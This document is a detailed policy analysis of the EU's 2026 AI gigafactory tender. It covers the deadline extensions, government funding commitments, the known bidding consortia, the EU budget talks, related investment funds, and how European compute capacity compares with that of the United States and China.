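Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the EU extended the deadline the first time "after receiving no bids". EuroHPC JU did not mention this in its November notice, so the claim rests on one Spanish business newspaper. It is plausible, but less significant than it seems.

On 22 October the original deadline was still three weeks away, and a bidder in a public tender gains nothing by filing early. EuroHPC JU accepted questions until about a week before the deadline and published the answers, so a reply to one group could make another change its plans. Under the timetable EuroHPC presented in June, national commitments became binding six weeks before the deadline, initially 1 October, so a consortium that filed in September would not have known for certain how much its government would pay.

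So the inbox would probably have been empty in October even if ten good bids had been on the way. The extension is better evidence of trouble, because a buyer that expects plenty of finished bids has little reason to give everyone three more weeks. On 24 September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) also reported that the Spanish bid was far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

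In its November notice, EuroHPC JU referred to "draft and submitted tenders", which could mean that some bids had arrived by then. It could also be a standard phrase used whether or not any bids have arrived.

### What governments have committed

EuroHPC JU planned to publish each state's commitment in an annex to the tender specifications on the day the call opened. In the 28 July version, the annex contains only a note that it "will be completed soon". Press reports give amounts for two of the ten possible host countries. France promised €100 million on the first day. Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Both sums are the minimum for the first phase of one site.

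The same minimums apply to the other eight countries, but several governments may share the cost of one site. If all ten countries reserved the minimum for one site each, they would set aside €1.5 billion, while seven sites need €1 billion in total. In its early guidance, EuroHPC JU told governments that the exact sum would be fixed only at the award, once the cost of the winning project was known.

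EuroHPC JU did not name the governments that needed more time in November. At least one is presumably among the 13 states in Lot 1, of which five are possible hosts and eight are contributors. If the six-week rule still applied, these states should have confirmed their funding by 22 October to meet the 3 December deadline. EuroHPC postponed Lot 1 two weeks after the October date. France is less likely than the others to have needed more time because it had already announced a sum in a press release, though that money would still have to be included in the budget.

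Under the six-week rule, the new deadline gives a date of 24 December. That suits most European parliaments, which vote on the next year's budget in the autumn, but a budget delayed until January would be too late. EuroHPC had a good reason to wait, because no site can win without its host government's money, and good bids could have failed over a late parliamentary vote if it had kept to 3 December.

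EuroHPC may have left Lot 2 unchanged because all five governments had confirmed their funding. It could also have proceeded without one or two of them, because three countries are enough to fill that lot.

### The known bidding groups

Bidders have reasons to reveal little about their plans. EuroHPC treats bids as confidential and tells bidders not to jeopardize that confidentiality, and no group wants its rivals to know its price or size. The table lists the groups that had announced a bid or appeared in press reports by early December. A dash means that those accounts did not include the detail.

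| Bid | Members | Site | Lot | National money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | SETT, Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing, the Catalan government | Móra la Nova, Catalonia | Large | – |
| Portugal | Banco Português de Fomento steers the bid | Sines | Large | Up to €200 million |
| Polarise | Polarise and partners | – | Large, if the site is in Germany | – |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia, Verda | Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and a site in Sweden | Probably medium | – |
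| French bid | Mistral was in talks to join in June | – | Medium | €100 million |
| ÆTHER | SiPearl, 2CRSi and partners | – | – | – |

Greece and Italy also backed the larger size, but searches in English and Spanish found no named bidder or site in either country. Both may well have bids that only the local press has covered. Chip counts are missing for every group, and the only power figure is an initial 54 MW in early plans for the Spanish site, slightly above EuroHPC's guide range of 20–50 MW for the first phase of a large site.

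### Spain and Portugal

Spain's bid is the best documented. SETT is a state-owned company that invests in technology, ACS is a construction group and Multiverse Computing is an AI company. Telefónica, ACS and Banco Santander will together hold 47% of the company that builds and runs the site, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). If Telefónica takes no more than 15%, the upper end of what its chief operating officer had suggested, ACS and Santander will together hold at least 32%.

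On the day the call opened, Europa Press reported in the headline of *La Generalitat presenta la candidatura de gigafactoría de IA* (2026) that the Catalan government "presents" its candidacy. This was a political announcement, as the group had still not filed its bid in mid-November. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Catalan government had approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project and that the group had to submit its bid by 3 December. Castaño's *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial* (2026) reported the same day that the government had also given final approval to the site's planning scheme.

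Both approvals count as evidence in Spain's bid, but they were reported six days after the original deadline of 12 November. Spain could perhaps have filed on time with letters promising the approvals, but the experts would have had less reason to trust the plan. The three extra weeks therefore helped at least one bidder a great deal.

The project also faces local opposition from environmental groups and the trade union CGT, which have formed a coalition called Aturem la gigafactoria d'IA ("Let's stop the AI gigafactory") because of the water and energy the site would need. Alexandre (2026), in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*, compared its electricity use to that of 180,000 homes. If a home uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, that is an average of 72 MW, which is consistent with 54 MW of computing equipment plus cooling. The call requires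 150 MW of computing load in the second phase, so the full site could use more than twice the opponents' figure.

The Spanish group's membership raises a different problem. A state-owned company and the regional government belong to the group, while the Spanish state has to promise money for whichever site in Spain wins. In its early guidance, EuroHPC JU wrote that governments should not discuss future bids with particular consortia and should avoid anything that looked like preferential treatment. The rules allow public bodies to join a consortium, and EuroHPC rather than Spain selects the winner, but a second Spanish bidder would still have had good reason to doubt it was competing on equal terms.

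Portugal's arrangement is similar, since Banco Português de Fomento is the state's development bank. The site would be in Sines, on the Atlantic coast. The Portugal Brief said Sines has the undersea cables, deep-water port and power that a gigafactory needs. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching the project but worried about bureaucracy.

Spain and Portugal had earlier planned a joint proposal for Móra la Nova. The autumn reports treat Sines as a Portuguese bid, which would make the two countries rivals for the three large contracts. If they have instead linked the two sites in one bid, they would compete for a single contract and would have to share the EU money for one project.

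### Germany, France and the Nordic-Baltic group

Germany has the largest economy in the EU and backs the larger size, but its bid is unclear. Polarise (2026), an AI cloud company from Düsseldorf, announced on 7 August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which have far more money, were both hesitant in June. Either could have joined a bid since then without announcing it.

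ÆTHER is unusual because it plans to use European chips. ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reported that the group had applied to take part in the tender. The article appeared on 10 July, almost three weeks before the call opened, so the group can only have announced that it intended to apply. SiPearl designs general-purpose processors, which work alongside AI accelerators rather than replace them. Axelera makes AI chips, but they are not on EuroHPC's list, so ÆTHER would have to justify their score itself.

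The Nordic-Baltic group announced its plans on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nokia would supply the network between the sites, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide the platforms for training and running models. The partners want to operate all the sites as one gigafactory under European governance. Nscale can take part but cannot be the Coordinator because it is British. One of the other companies would presumably have to lead.

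The group is probably bidding for a medium site, because Finland is among the possible hosts in that lot and Estonia, Latvia and Sweden are among the contributors. If so, the second postponement helped the group a lot. Without the extra time, the partners would have had 17 days between their announcement and the deadline, and they had not yet chosen a location in Sweden.

The bid also suggests that some of the eight "contributing" countries may want a small site at home rather than just computing time in another country. EuroHPC JU's guidance allowed for this, since a state could make a limited commitment for an "antenna" of a full-size gigafactory elsewhere.

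Such an antenna can be cheap for the host. Suppose Oulu opened with 25,000 H100-equivalents and the other three sites with 2,500 each. EuroHPC divides the EU money in proportion to each site's size, so about €77 million of the €100 million would go to Oulu and just under €8 million to each of the others. Estonia, Latvia and Sweden would each have to match only their own share.

The disadvantage is that the bid depends on more governments, because EuroHPC JU requires a separate commitment letter from every country that hosts part of a project. If one of the four countries is late with its budget, the bid could be delayed or the partners could have to drop a site.

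### The deadline of 3 December

The deadline for large sites passed at 17:00 on 3 December. Searches of the English and Spanish press up to 5 December found no report of the number of bids, the bidders or their proposed sites, and no confirmation that the Spanish group had filed.

Two days of silence are not a bad sign, because EuroHPC JU has promised to disclose nothing about the award until it has sent letters to the bidders. It could still publish a total, as the Commission did in 2025. The first news may well come from a consortium or government announcing its own bid.

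The number of countries with a valid bid matters more than the number of bids, because a government may pay for only one site. If all five countries had valid bids, bidders would have to compete for the three contracts. If only three countries had one valid bid each, all three bids would win, and the scores for price and scale would decide only their order. If only two countries had valid bids, EuroHPC could not award all three contracts in the lot.

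### What the delays do to the calendar

EuroHPC JU originally planned to select the winners in "early 2027" and have the sites operating within 18 months. It did not give a new award date in its November notice, so the dates below assume that "early 2027" meant the end of March, that the evaluation takes as long as first planned, and that a winner signs its contract two months after the award.

| | Original plan | Large sites | Medium sites |
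|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Award | end of March 2027 | late April 2027 | late June 2027 |
| Contract | end of May 2027 | late June 2027 | late August 2027 |
| Latest opening | end of November 2028 | late December 2028 | late February 2029 |

Construction could still begin in 2027 for both lots, as Agence Europe reported in July. The postponements delay the large sites by only three weeks and the medium ones by 12. The medium sites could open in early 2029. A consortium that already has a building and a grid connection could be faster, because 18 months is a maximum.

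The mid-2028 target that Euronews reported in July was already doubtful before the postponements. A consortium would have had to sign by the end of December 2026 to allow 18 months of construction and open by the end of June 2028, but EuroHPC planned to choose the winners after December. The postponements make the target even less likely.

EuroHPC ranks the two lots separately, so it can award the large contracts without waiting for the medium bids. It might prefer to announce all seven sites together, which would look more balanced to governments, but that would delay the large sites by another two months for no technical reason.

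The reserve lists would also start at different times. A list for large sites approved in late April 2027 would expire in late April 2028, two months before the list for medium sites, unless the Governing Board extended it. If money for an eighth site became available in May 2028, only medium projects might still be on a valid list.

A further postponement for the medium sites would be riskier. The firm €400 million for them comes from the 2021–2027 budget, so EuroHPC has to commit it by the end of 2027. In the example, the contracts are signed about four months before then, which leaves enough time for a slow evaluation or a difficult negotiation, but probably not for another extension as long as the last one followed by a dispute over the result.

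## The next EU budget and the larger plans of November 2026

The winning consortia will probably sign their contracts in mid-2027, before anyone knows whether the EU can pay for the expansions. The €4 billion for the expansions depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034. On 27 November 2026, the leaders of the 27 member states ended a summit early without agreeing on that budget. Within a week, €50 billion for AI and quantum computing and €500 billion for keeping up with AI also made the news, but neither sum guarantees the gigafactories any money.

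### From a budget deal to a purchase order

EuroHPC cannot buy computing time for the expansions until the EU has completed five steps.

| Step | Who decides | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term budget for 2028–2034 | All 27 governments, with Parliament's consent | No agreement |
| Spending programmes | A qualified majority of governments, and Parliament | Proposed, not yet law |
| Successor to EuroHPC | A qualified majority of governments, after consulting Parliament | Does not exist |
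| Financing decision and work programme | The Commission and the new body | Cannot start yet |
| EU budget for the year 2028 | A qualified majority of governments, and Parliament | Due at the end of 2027 |

A qualified majority requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A single government can therefore block the long-term budget but none of the later steps. Parliament can also block the long-term budget, because at least 361 of its 720 members must vote in favour.

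The most likely source of the €4 billion is the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission wants to create for industry and technology. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* describes the fund and its digital section as the main vehicle for technology investment in the next budget. The proposed fund is worth €450 billion, according to the EU website Transition Pathways, so the €4 billion would be less than 1% of it.

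The leaders agreed on the 2021–2027 budget in July 2020, and the Council adopted EuroHPC's current founding regulation almost a year later, in July 2021. With the same gap, a deal on the next budget in December 2026 would produce a successor to EuroHPC around December 2027, just in time for the earliest date EuroHPC can award the new money. A deal in autumn 2027 would delay the successor to autumn 2028.

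The gigafactories could withstand a delay of that length. In the earlier example of a contract signed in mid-2027, the expansion had to open by about the end of 2030. If construction takes 12 months, the second phase would have to begin by the end of 2029.

If the EU has no new long-term budget by the end of 2027, its treaties extend the 2027 spending limits. That would keep the EU running, but it would not provide the €4 billion. The current spending programmes end in 2027, and the EU would have to extend them separately.

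### Who wants a smaller budget and who wants a larger one

The Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion in July 2025. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits as president of the European Council, proposed €1.78 trillion instead. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) puts the difference at €204 billion, about 10%. EUalive's *Costa trims EU budget proposal by 10% to woo frugal states* (2026) presents the cut as an offer to governments that want to spend less.

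It did not satisfy them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted deeper cuts, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the proposed ones a "strategic mistake". Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria skipped some of Costa's small-group meetings because they objected to the format.

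Members of the European Parliament, by contrast, warned Costa the day before the summit that they would not approve the budget unless it grew, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026). Parliament may therefore reject any total low enough for Merz to accept.

The division of the budget matters more for the gigafactories than its total. The €4 billion is about 0.2% of Costa's proposal, and his cuts are uneven. Spending on competitiveness would still rise by 120% compared with 2021–2027, while The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports a 21% cut to the Commission's plans for spending outside the EU. Competitiveness may also have been cut, since the Commission spoke of tripling the money for its new fund and a 120% rise is only a little more than double, but the two figures may not cover the same programmes.

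The bigger risk is that nobody at the summit seems to have argued for AI computing. Germany, Spain and Italy all back a large gigafactory, which could receive up to €800 million from the next budget, but in reports of the talks they argue about defence, farms and regions. If the leaders need a few billion euros for a last-minute compromise, they could easily take it from a programme that nobody is defending.

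The leaders will try again on 17–18 December, and Merz said the meeting could run longer. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year because several countries hold elections in 2027. Macron said he could not conclude the talks after 31 December, with a French presidential election approaching, but the Italian and Dutch prime ministers did not feel bound by that date. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) described "serious doubt" about an agreement in 2026.

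Bidders would learn little even from a deal in December, because it would set totals only for broad areas of spending. The amount for gigafactories would come later. Groups bidding for large sites had to file by 3 December regardless. Those bidding for medium sites have until 4 February, so they might know by then how much the EU intends to spend on competitiveness.

### The €50 billion for AI and quantum computing

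On 25 November, the day before the summit, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with a target size of €50 billion. *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the fund would buy shares in European companies, although CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) makes it sound like a spending plan for those two technologies. The fund's legal basis is in the Quantum Act, a draft law that the Commission presented the same day, but Virkkunen said the fund would cover every technology the EU considers critical.

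The Commission wants to finance companies that need larger investments than existing EU schemes provide. According to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), a HedgeCo.Net article based on reporting by Politico, those schemes invest up to €30 million or €300 million in a company, depending on the scheme. Companies seeking more than that often look to the United States or Asia. "No company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance," Virkkunen said.

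The draft law gives the fund no fixed budget. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, reports that the money would come from EU programmes, national governments, the European Investment Bank and private investors. The fund should start by 2028, according to the same article. The Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one, so the public share of €50 billion would be about €7 billion. The EU's own part would be smaller, because governments and the bank would provide some of the €7 billion.

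None of the reports mentions setting money aside for computing sites, and the €50 billion does not include the gigafactories' €4 billion. The EU would spend the €4 billion on computing time, which it would pay for after a site opened. The new fund would instead buy shares in companies, which gives them money before they build anything.

That could help a gigafactory, because a large public shareholder would make it easier for a consortium to raise the billions it needs for equipment before the public payments start. But a fund that starts in 2028 would come too late for the first phase, when consortia have to order their chips. It might help with the expansion, if the fund's managers consider data centres a good investment.

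The two plans may also compete, since both need money from the next long-term budget. A government that wants to show support for European technology might prefer shares in a promising company to computing hours at a site in another country.

The new fund matches the €50 billion that von der Leyen promised in Paris in February 2025 only in size. She presented that sum as the EU's addition to €150 billion from companies, whereas the new fund's €50 billion is the total, about €43 billion of which would be private.

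The €5 billion for gigafactories is easily confused with the Scaleup Europe Fund, a separate fund that invests in growing companies. The Commission completed the legal steps for that fund, which also has a target of €5 billion, on 4 August, five days after the July gigafactory call opened, according to the European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). The fund has already bought into ICEYE, a Finnish satellite firm.

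### The €500 billion blueprint

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-chief executive of the German software company SAP, published recommendations to von der Leyen. His blueprint has no legal force and no budget, so the NewsIreland.EU headline *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) is an overstatement.

HedgeCo.Net had already given the €500 billion on 25 November as the Commission's estimate for a broader push for technological sovereignty, so this number does not seem to be Snabe's either. NewsIreland.EU calls it the EU's estimate of what keeping up with AI will cost. Von der Leyen said it included mining the minerals needed for chips, building computing technology and supplying energy, and that most of it would come from private companies. The EU also wants to triple Europe's share of the world's AI computing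 to 15% by 2030.

Snabe called for Europe to move urgently, but he emphasized using AI. He thought the advantage would go to whichever society uses AI best and most responsibly, rather than to the one with the strongest models. Using AI well is a reasonable aim for a continent with strong industries, but it only partly supports the case for gigafactories. A machine builder that wants to run existing models needs affordable computing nearby, but not a site large enough to train the world's most powerful model.

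Ireland has not objected to the blueprint in the way the headline implies, though it has reason to be wary of a push for European technology because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The statement in the article dates from November 2025, when the Irish AI minister, Niamh Smyth, said that Europe could shape its digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation" and to trusted partners. The July call would not trouble her much, since American companies may join the bidding groups, supply the chips and rent most of a site.

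### How to read the sums

The table sorts the announcements by how certain the money is. Appropriated money is in a budget the EU has adopted. Proposed money still needs a decision by the EU or a government. A dash means there is no figure.

| Announcement | Headline sum | Appropriated | Public money proposed | Private money hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactory call, July 2026 | €30 billion | €1 billion | €9 billion (€4 billion from the EU, €5 billion from governments) | €20 billion |
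| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | Some, from existing programmes | The rest of €50 billion | €150 billion |
| European Competitiveness Fund | Over €1 trillion | None | €450 billion | Over €550 billion |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | None | About €7 billion | About €43 billion |
| Estimate for keeping up with AI | €500 billion | None | – | Most of it |

The last three plans in the table have no firm public money, and even the gigafactory call will have only about €2 billion once governments confirm their share of the first phase.

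The rows should not be added together because they may overlap. The Competitiveness Fund could pay for the gigafactories and for part of the equity fund. Open Future also lists a target of €100 billion for "cloud, AI and gigafactories" and another of €200 billion for data centres by 2036. The same private investment in a gigafactory could count towards the July call, one or both of these targets, and the €500 billion.

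The EU's past targets are a reason to be careful with the last column. Gupta reviewed the EU's record and found that it does well when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and badly when it depends on other people's money. In 2018 the Commission set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment, and its own monitoring service estimated that the EU reached 40% to 45% of that in 2019. By contrast, governments paid for EuroHPC's supercomputers, and these were built.

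The Chips Act, the EU's 2022 plan for semiconductors, is the closest parallel to the gigafactories. The EU directly managed about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion the plan was supposed to mobilise. The Commission now credits the act with €80 billion of investment, so a large part of the expected money may well have arrived. But the aim was to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, and the Commission forecasts 11.7%. Intel also gave up its planned factory in Magdeburg, although Germany had promised the company almost €9.9 billion.

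The gigafactories fall somewhere between the supercomputers and the Chips Act. The EU guarantees a market, which Gupta counts as a strength, but only for a small part of each site. The rest depends on private investors and customers, as the Chips Act did.

### Two outcomes for a large gigafactory

Suppose a consortium signs its contract in mid-2027 and opens a large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. The table compares the results if the next budget provides the full €4 billion and if it provides nothing. Both cases use the price assumed earlier, €1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour.

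| | With the €4 billion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| EU money for the site | Up to €1 billion | Up to €200 million |
| National money | At least as much | At least as much |
| Minimum size | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Public share of the computing time | About 30% | 15%, or 6% if the consortium expands anyway |

If the EU provides the money, EuroHPC's successor can offer a second purchase contract, worth up to €800 million, for a gigafactory's expansion. The host government, alone or with others, has to add at least the same amount. It made a firm commitment only for the first phase, so it could still refuse, and the EU could not pay without matching money.

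Once the second phase begins, the consortium has 12 months to reach at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. To receive the full €800 million, it has to spend about €4.7 billion on new equipment before the public buyers pay for any of the extra hours. The consortium had to submit a binding plan for the expansion with its bid, but the EU and the government owe nothing for the expansion until they sign the second contract.

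If the EU provides nothing, the first contract continues. The EU and the host government still have to buy up to €400 million of computing time over five years, and the consortium has to deliver it at the agreed price and keep its Coordinator under European control. The consortium has no duty to expand, but it would have little ground to claim compensation for the missing €1.6 billion, because EuroHPC JU made the second phase "subject to the availability" of funds.

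The consortium would then have a site planned for at least 150 MW, with computers that might use 20 to 50 MW. It could leave the rest empty, but finding private customers would be more attractive because land with a large power connection is scarce. The most likely customers include the American cloud companies. Europe would get a full-size data centre, but the public buyers would have only about 6% of its capacity.

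Some public money could still come from states that do not host a site, because EuroHPC JU lets them buy computing time through further contracts under the same framework. A government with urgent needs could use this option, but a few national orders would hardly replace €1.6 billion.

The EU could also settle on an amount in between, because the amounts for the second phase are maximums. With €2 billion, EuroHPC's successor could support the full expansion of two large sites and one medium one, which would disappoint four governments. It could instead offer all seven sites half the planned amount, but a consortium that had counted on €1.6 billion of public orders might not find a bank willing to finance the expansion if those orders came to only €800 million.

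## How far the gigafactories would narrow the gap with the United States and China

At the full size the call requires, the seven gigafactories together would have about half the computing power that Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, had in late 2026. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

The minimums for the seven sites add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 600,000 in Phase 2, with 930 megawatts (MW) for the computers. The most detailed figures for other countries come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company reports. Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, but it considers only 8-bit operations, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. EuroHPC's formula includes memory speed and operations at other precisions, so a comparison requires a conversion.

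In the call, one Nvidia Rubin chip counts as 7.26 H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's scale it counts as about 8.8, judging by the figures for a planned site in Iowa in *AI data centers updates*. If the consortia buy Rubin chips, the call's 600,000 H100-equivalents would be about 730,000 on Epoch's scale.

| | H100-equivalents (Epoch's scale) | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories, Phase 1 minimum | about 270,000 | 120–270 MW (guide range) |
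| Seven gigafactories, Phase 2 minimum | about 730,000 | 930 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Tennessee) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle for OpenAI, Texas) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon for Anthropic, Indiana) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei, Inner Mongolia) | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| JUPITER (EuroHPC, Germany) | about 24,000 | – |

About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Even if Epoch had overstated Colossus 2's computing power by that factor, the site would still have more than all seven gigafactories combined at their minimum size.

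Europe compares better on power, because the call specifies far more electricity than the minimum number of modern chips needs. If the consortia used all 930 MW for Rubin chips, at Nvidia's rate of 40,000 per 100 MW, they would have 372,000 chips. On Epoch's scale, that is about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Colossus 2. At the €100,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips would cost about €37 billion, more than the Commission hopes to raise in total.

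Some companies have considered building well beyond the minimum. BeBeez reported that in 2025 the French cloud company Scaleway announced a consortium called AION, which planned more than 288,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost four times what a medium site needs at full size, but a winning consortium would not be required to build on that scale.

The gigafactories would make a large difference within Europe. According to Quartz, the Commission expects them and the AI factories together to have more than twice the EU's present AI computing capacity. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) treats the 19 AI factories as the whole of the present capacity. If that is the baseline, the Commission's estimate is low, because no AI factory is more powerful than JUPITER and all 19 together therefore have at most 456,000 H100-equivalents, probably far fewer. If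 the baseline includes private data centres, doubling it would be a larger increase and harder to check.

### China is closer than the United States

A large gigafactory at full size would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's scale, similar to the largest Chinese sites today. In June 2026, Epoch estimated that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000. Huawei's site at Horinger has 81,000, and Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for early 2028.

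China has many more such sites, however, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them in foreign data centres. The estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million because nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring in or Chinese companies rent. At full size, the seven gigafactories would have about a quarter as much computing power as the central estimate for China.

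China and Europe also face different limits. American export controls keep China from buying the best chips, and Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory its own chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. European consortia can order from Nvidia as long as Washington allows it, so they are short of money and customers rather than chips.

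### What will have changed by the opening dates

The first gigafactories have until about the end of 2028 to open, and the expansions will come in 2029 or later. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That pace seems unlikely to last, because it would give the largest site about 16 million H100-equivalents in December 2028, and ChinaTalk puts the total for the whole world at 20 million.

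Sites under construction are a better guide. In Epoch's June data, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is projected to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The seven gigafactories together would have 7% of that in Phase 1 and 20% in Phase 2. Hyperion could turn out smaller than projected. In October, Epoch cut its projection for another very large site from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

American companies also build faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025 and had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running by October. In less than eight months, it installed about as much computing capacity as all seven gigafactories together must have in Phase 1. Each European consortium has 18 months to install a small fraction of that.

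*AI power play*, by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, puts American AI supercomputing capacity at 17 times Europe's. Doubling European capacity by 2030 would reduce that ratio only if American capacity less than doubled over the same period. OpenAI alone quadrupled its computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The programme will therefore probably not narrow the gap with the United States, though the gap would be wider without it.

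### Spending in the United States and China

Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment memo from May, puts the capital spending of the four largest American technology companies at about $725 billion this year, 77% more than in 2025. DW's *AI* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of $650 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Not all of this is for AI, and some of it pays for data centres in Europe. But at either rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the whole €30 billion gigafactory programme (about $34 billion) in less than three weeks, and at the higher rate they spend the equivalent of the €1 billion in firm funding in 14 hours.

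OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, more than the total that governments and investors are supposed to put into seven gigafactories.

For China, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $70 billion in spending by the country's internet companies. That is about a tenth of the American total and twice the gigafactory programme. Introl sells data-centre services and the figure is a forecast, so it is useful for little more than the order of magnitude.

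American spending may not keep rising at this rate. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Five large companies were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more than their operations brought in, and would then rely more on savings and borrowing. But in a separate study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

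### The supporters' case

Supporters of the gigafactories see the fact that Europe is far behind as the reason to build them. The Commission argued in its 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the EU, that co-investment would allow the next generation of AI models for science, government and industry to be developed in Europe. Batista Cabanas and Heinz write that even Europe's best supercomputers suit traditional scientific computing better than large-scale AI.

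Private AI supercomputers have also outpaced those of governments and universities, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Without new sites, European researchers would have to study the resulting models from the outside or ask an American company for access. In its June 2026 report, the Commission warned that businesses would likewise go on relying on American AI providers at the expense of European ones, according to the Associated Press.

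The second part of the case is that the advance purchase should make it easier for builders to borrow. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform calls it a "strong public anchor" for much larger private investment. By the Commission's figures, each euro from the EU brings in one from national governments and four from investors.

Supporters also want to protect users who would lose out in an open market. When chips are scarce, data centre operators prefer a customer who books thousands of them for years to a university group that needs 500 for three weeks. EuroHPC JU would hold a guaranteed share of the computing hours for such users at an agreed price. This argument is the easiest to defend because it does not depend on Europe catching up with the United States or China. The European AI Forum "fully" supports the gigafactories as critical infrastructure, despite its worries about American cloud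 companies.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that the sites will be large enough, or ready soon enough, to train leading models. Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out "dozens" of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If that means at least 24, each run needs at most about 42,000 of them. A large gigafactory could open with roughly that many at the end of 2028, enough to train one model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

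Adding up the capacity of the seven sites also overstates Europe's position. The sites would belong to competing consortia, be hundreds of kilometres apart and possibly use different chips, so no developer could easily use them as one machine. Introl reports a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that is true of training large models, someone would still have to persuade seven operators to reserve their machines for the same customer.

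Sceptics also argue that private data centres are coming anyway. In Sines, where Portugal wants to put its gigafactory, the developer Start Campus already has a building with 12,600 Nvidia chips that Microsoft uses, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*. A second building should open in September 2027. Nscale, which owns the chips, plans to install more than 66,000 Rubin chips there for Microsoft. Together, all seven gigafactories need only about 30,300 such chips to meet their Phase 1 minimums, and they will probably open a year or more later.

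In Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026), Zuzanna Warso asks how much of the €150 billion that investors pledged in Paris would have been invested anyway. Venture capital for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025. The investors made their pledge conditional on simpler rules, so if they would have invested regardless, the EU may be changing its laws in return for very little.

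Sines is only partial evidence for this view. Microsoft signed a multiyear deal to lease capacity there, as The Next Web reported, and few European companies could make a commitment of that size. The deal shows that private investors will build large sites in Europe for an American tenant, but not that they would build them for European laboratories and small companies without public help.

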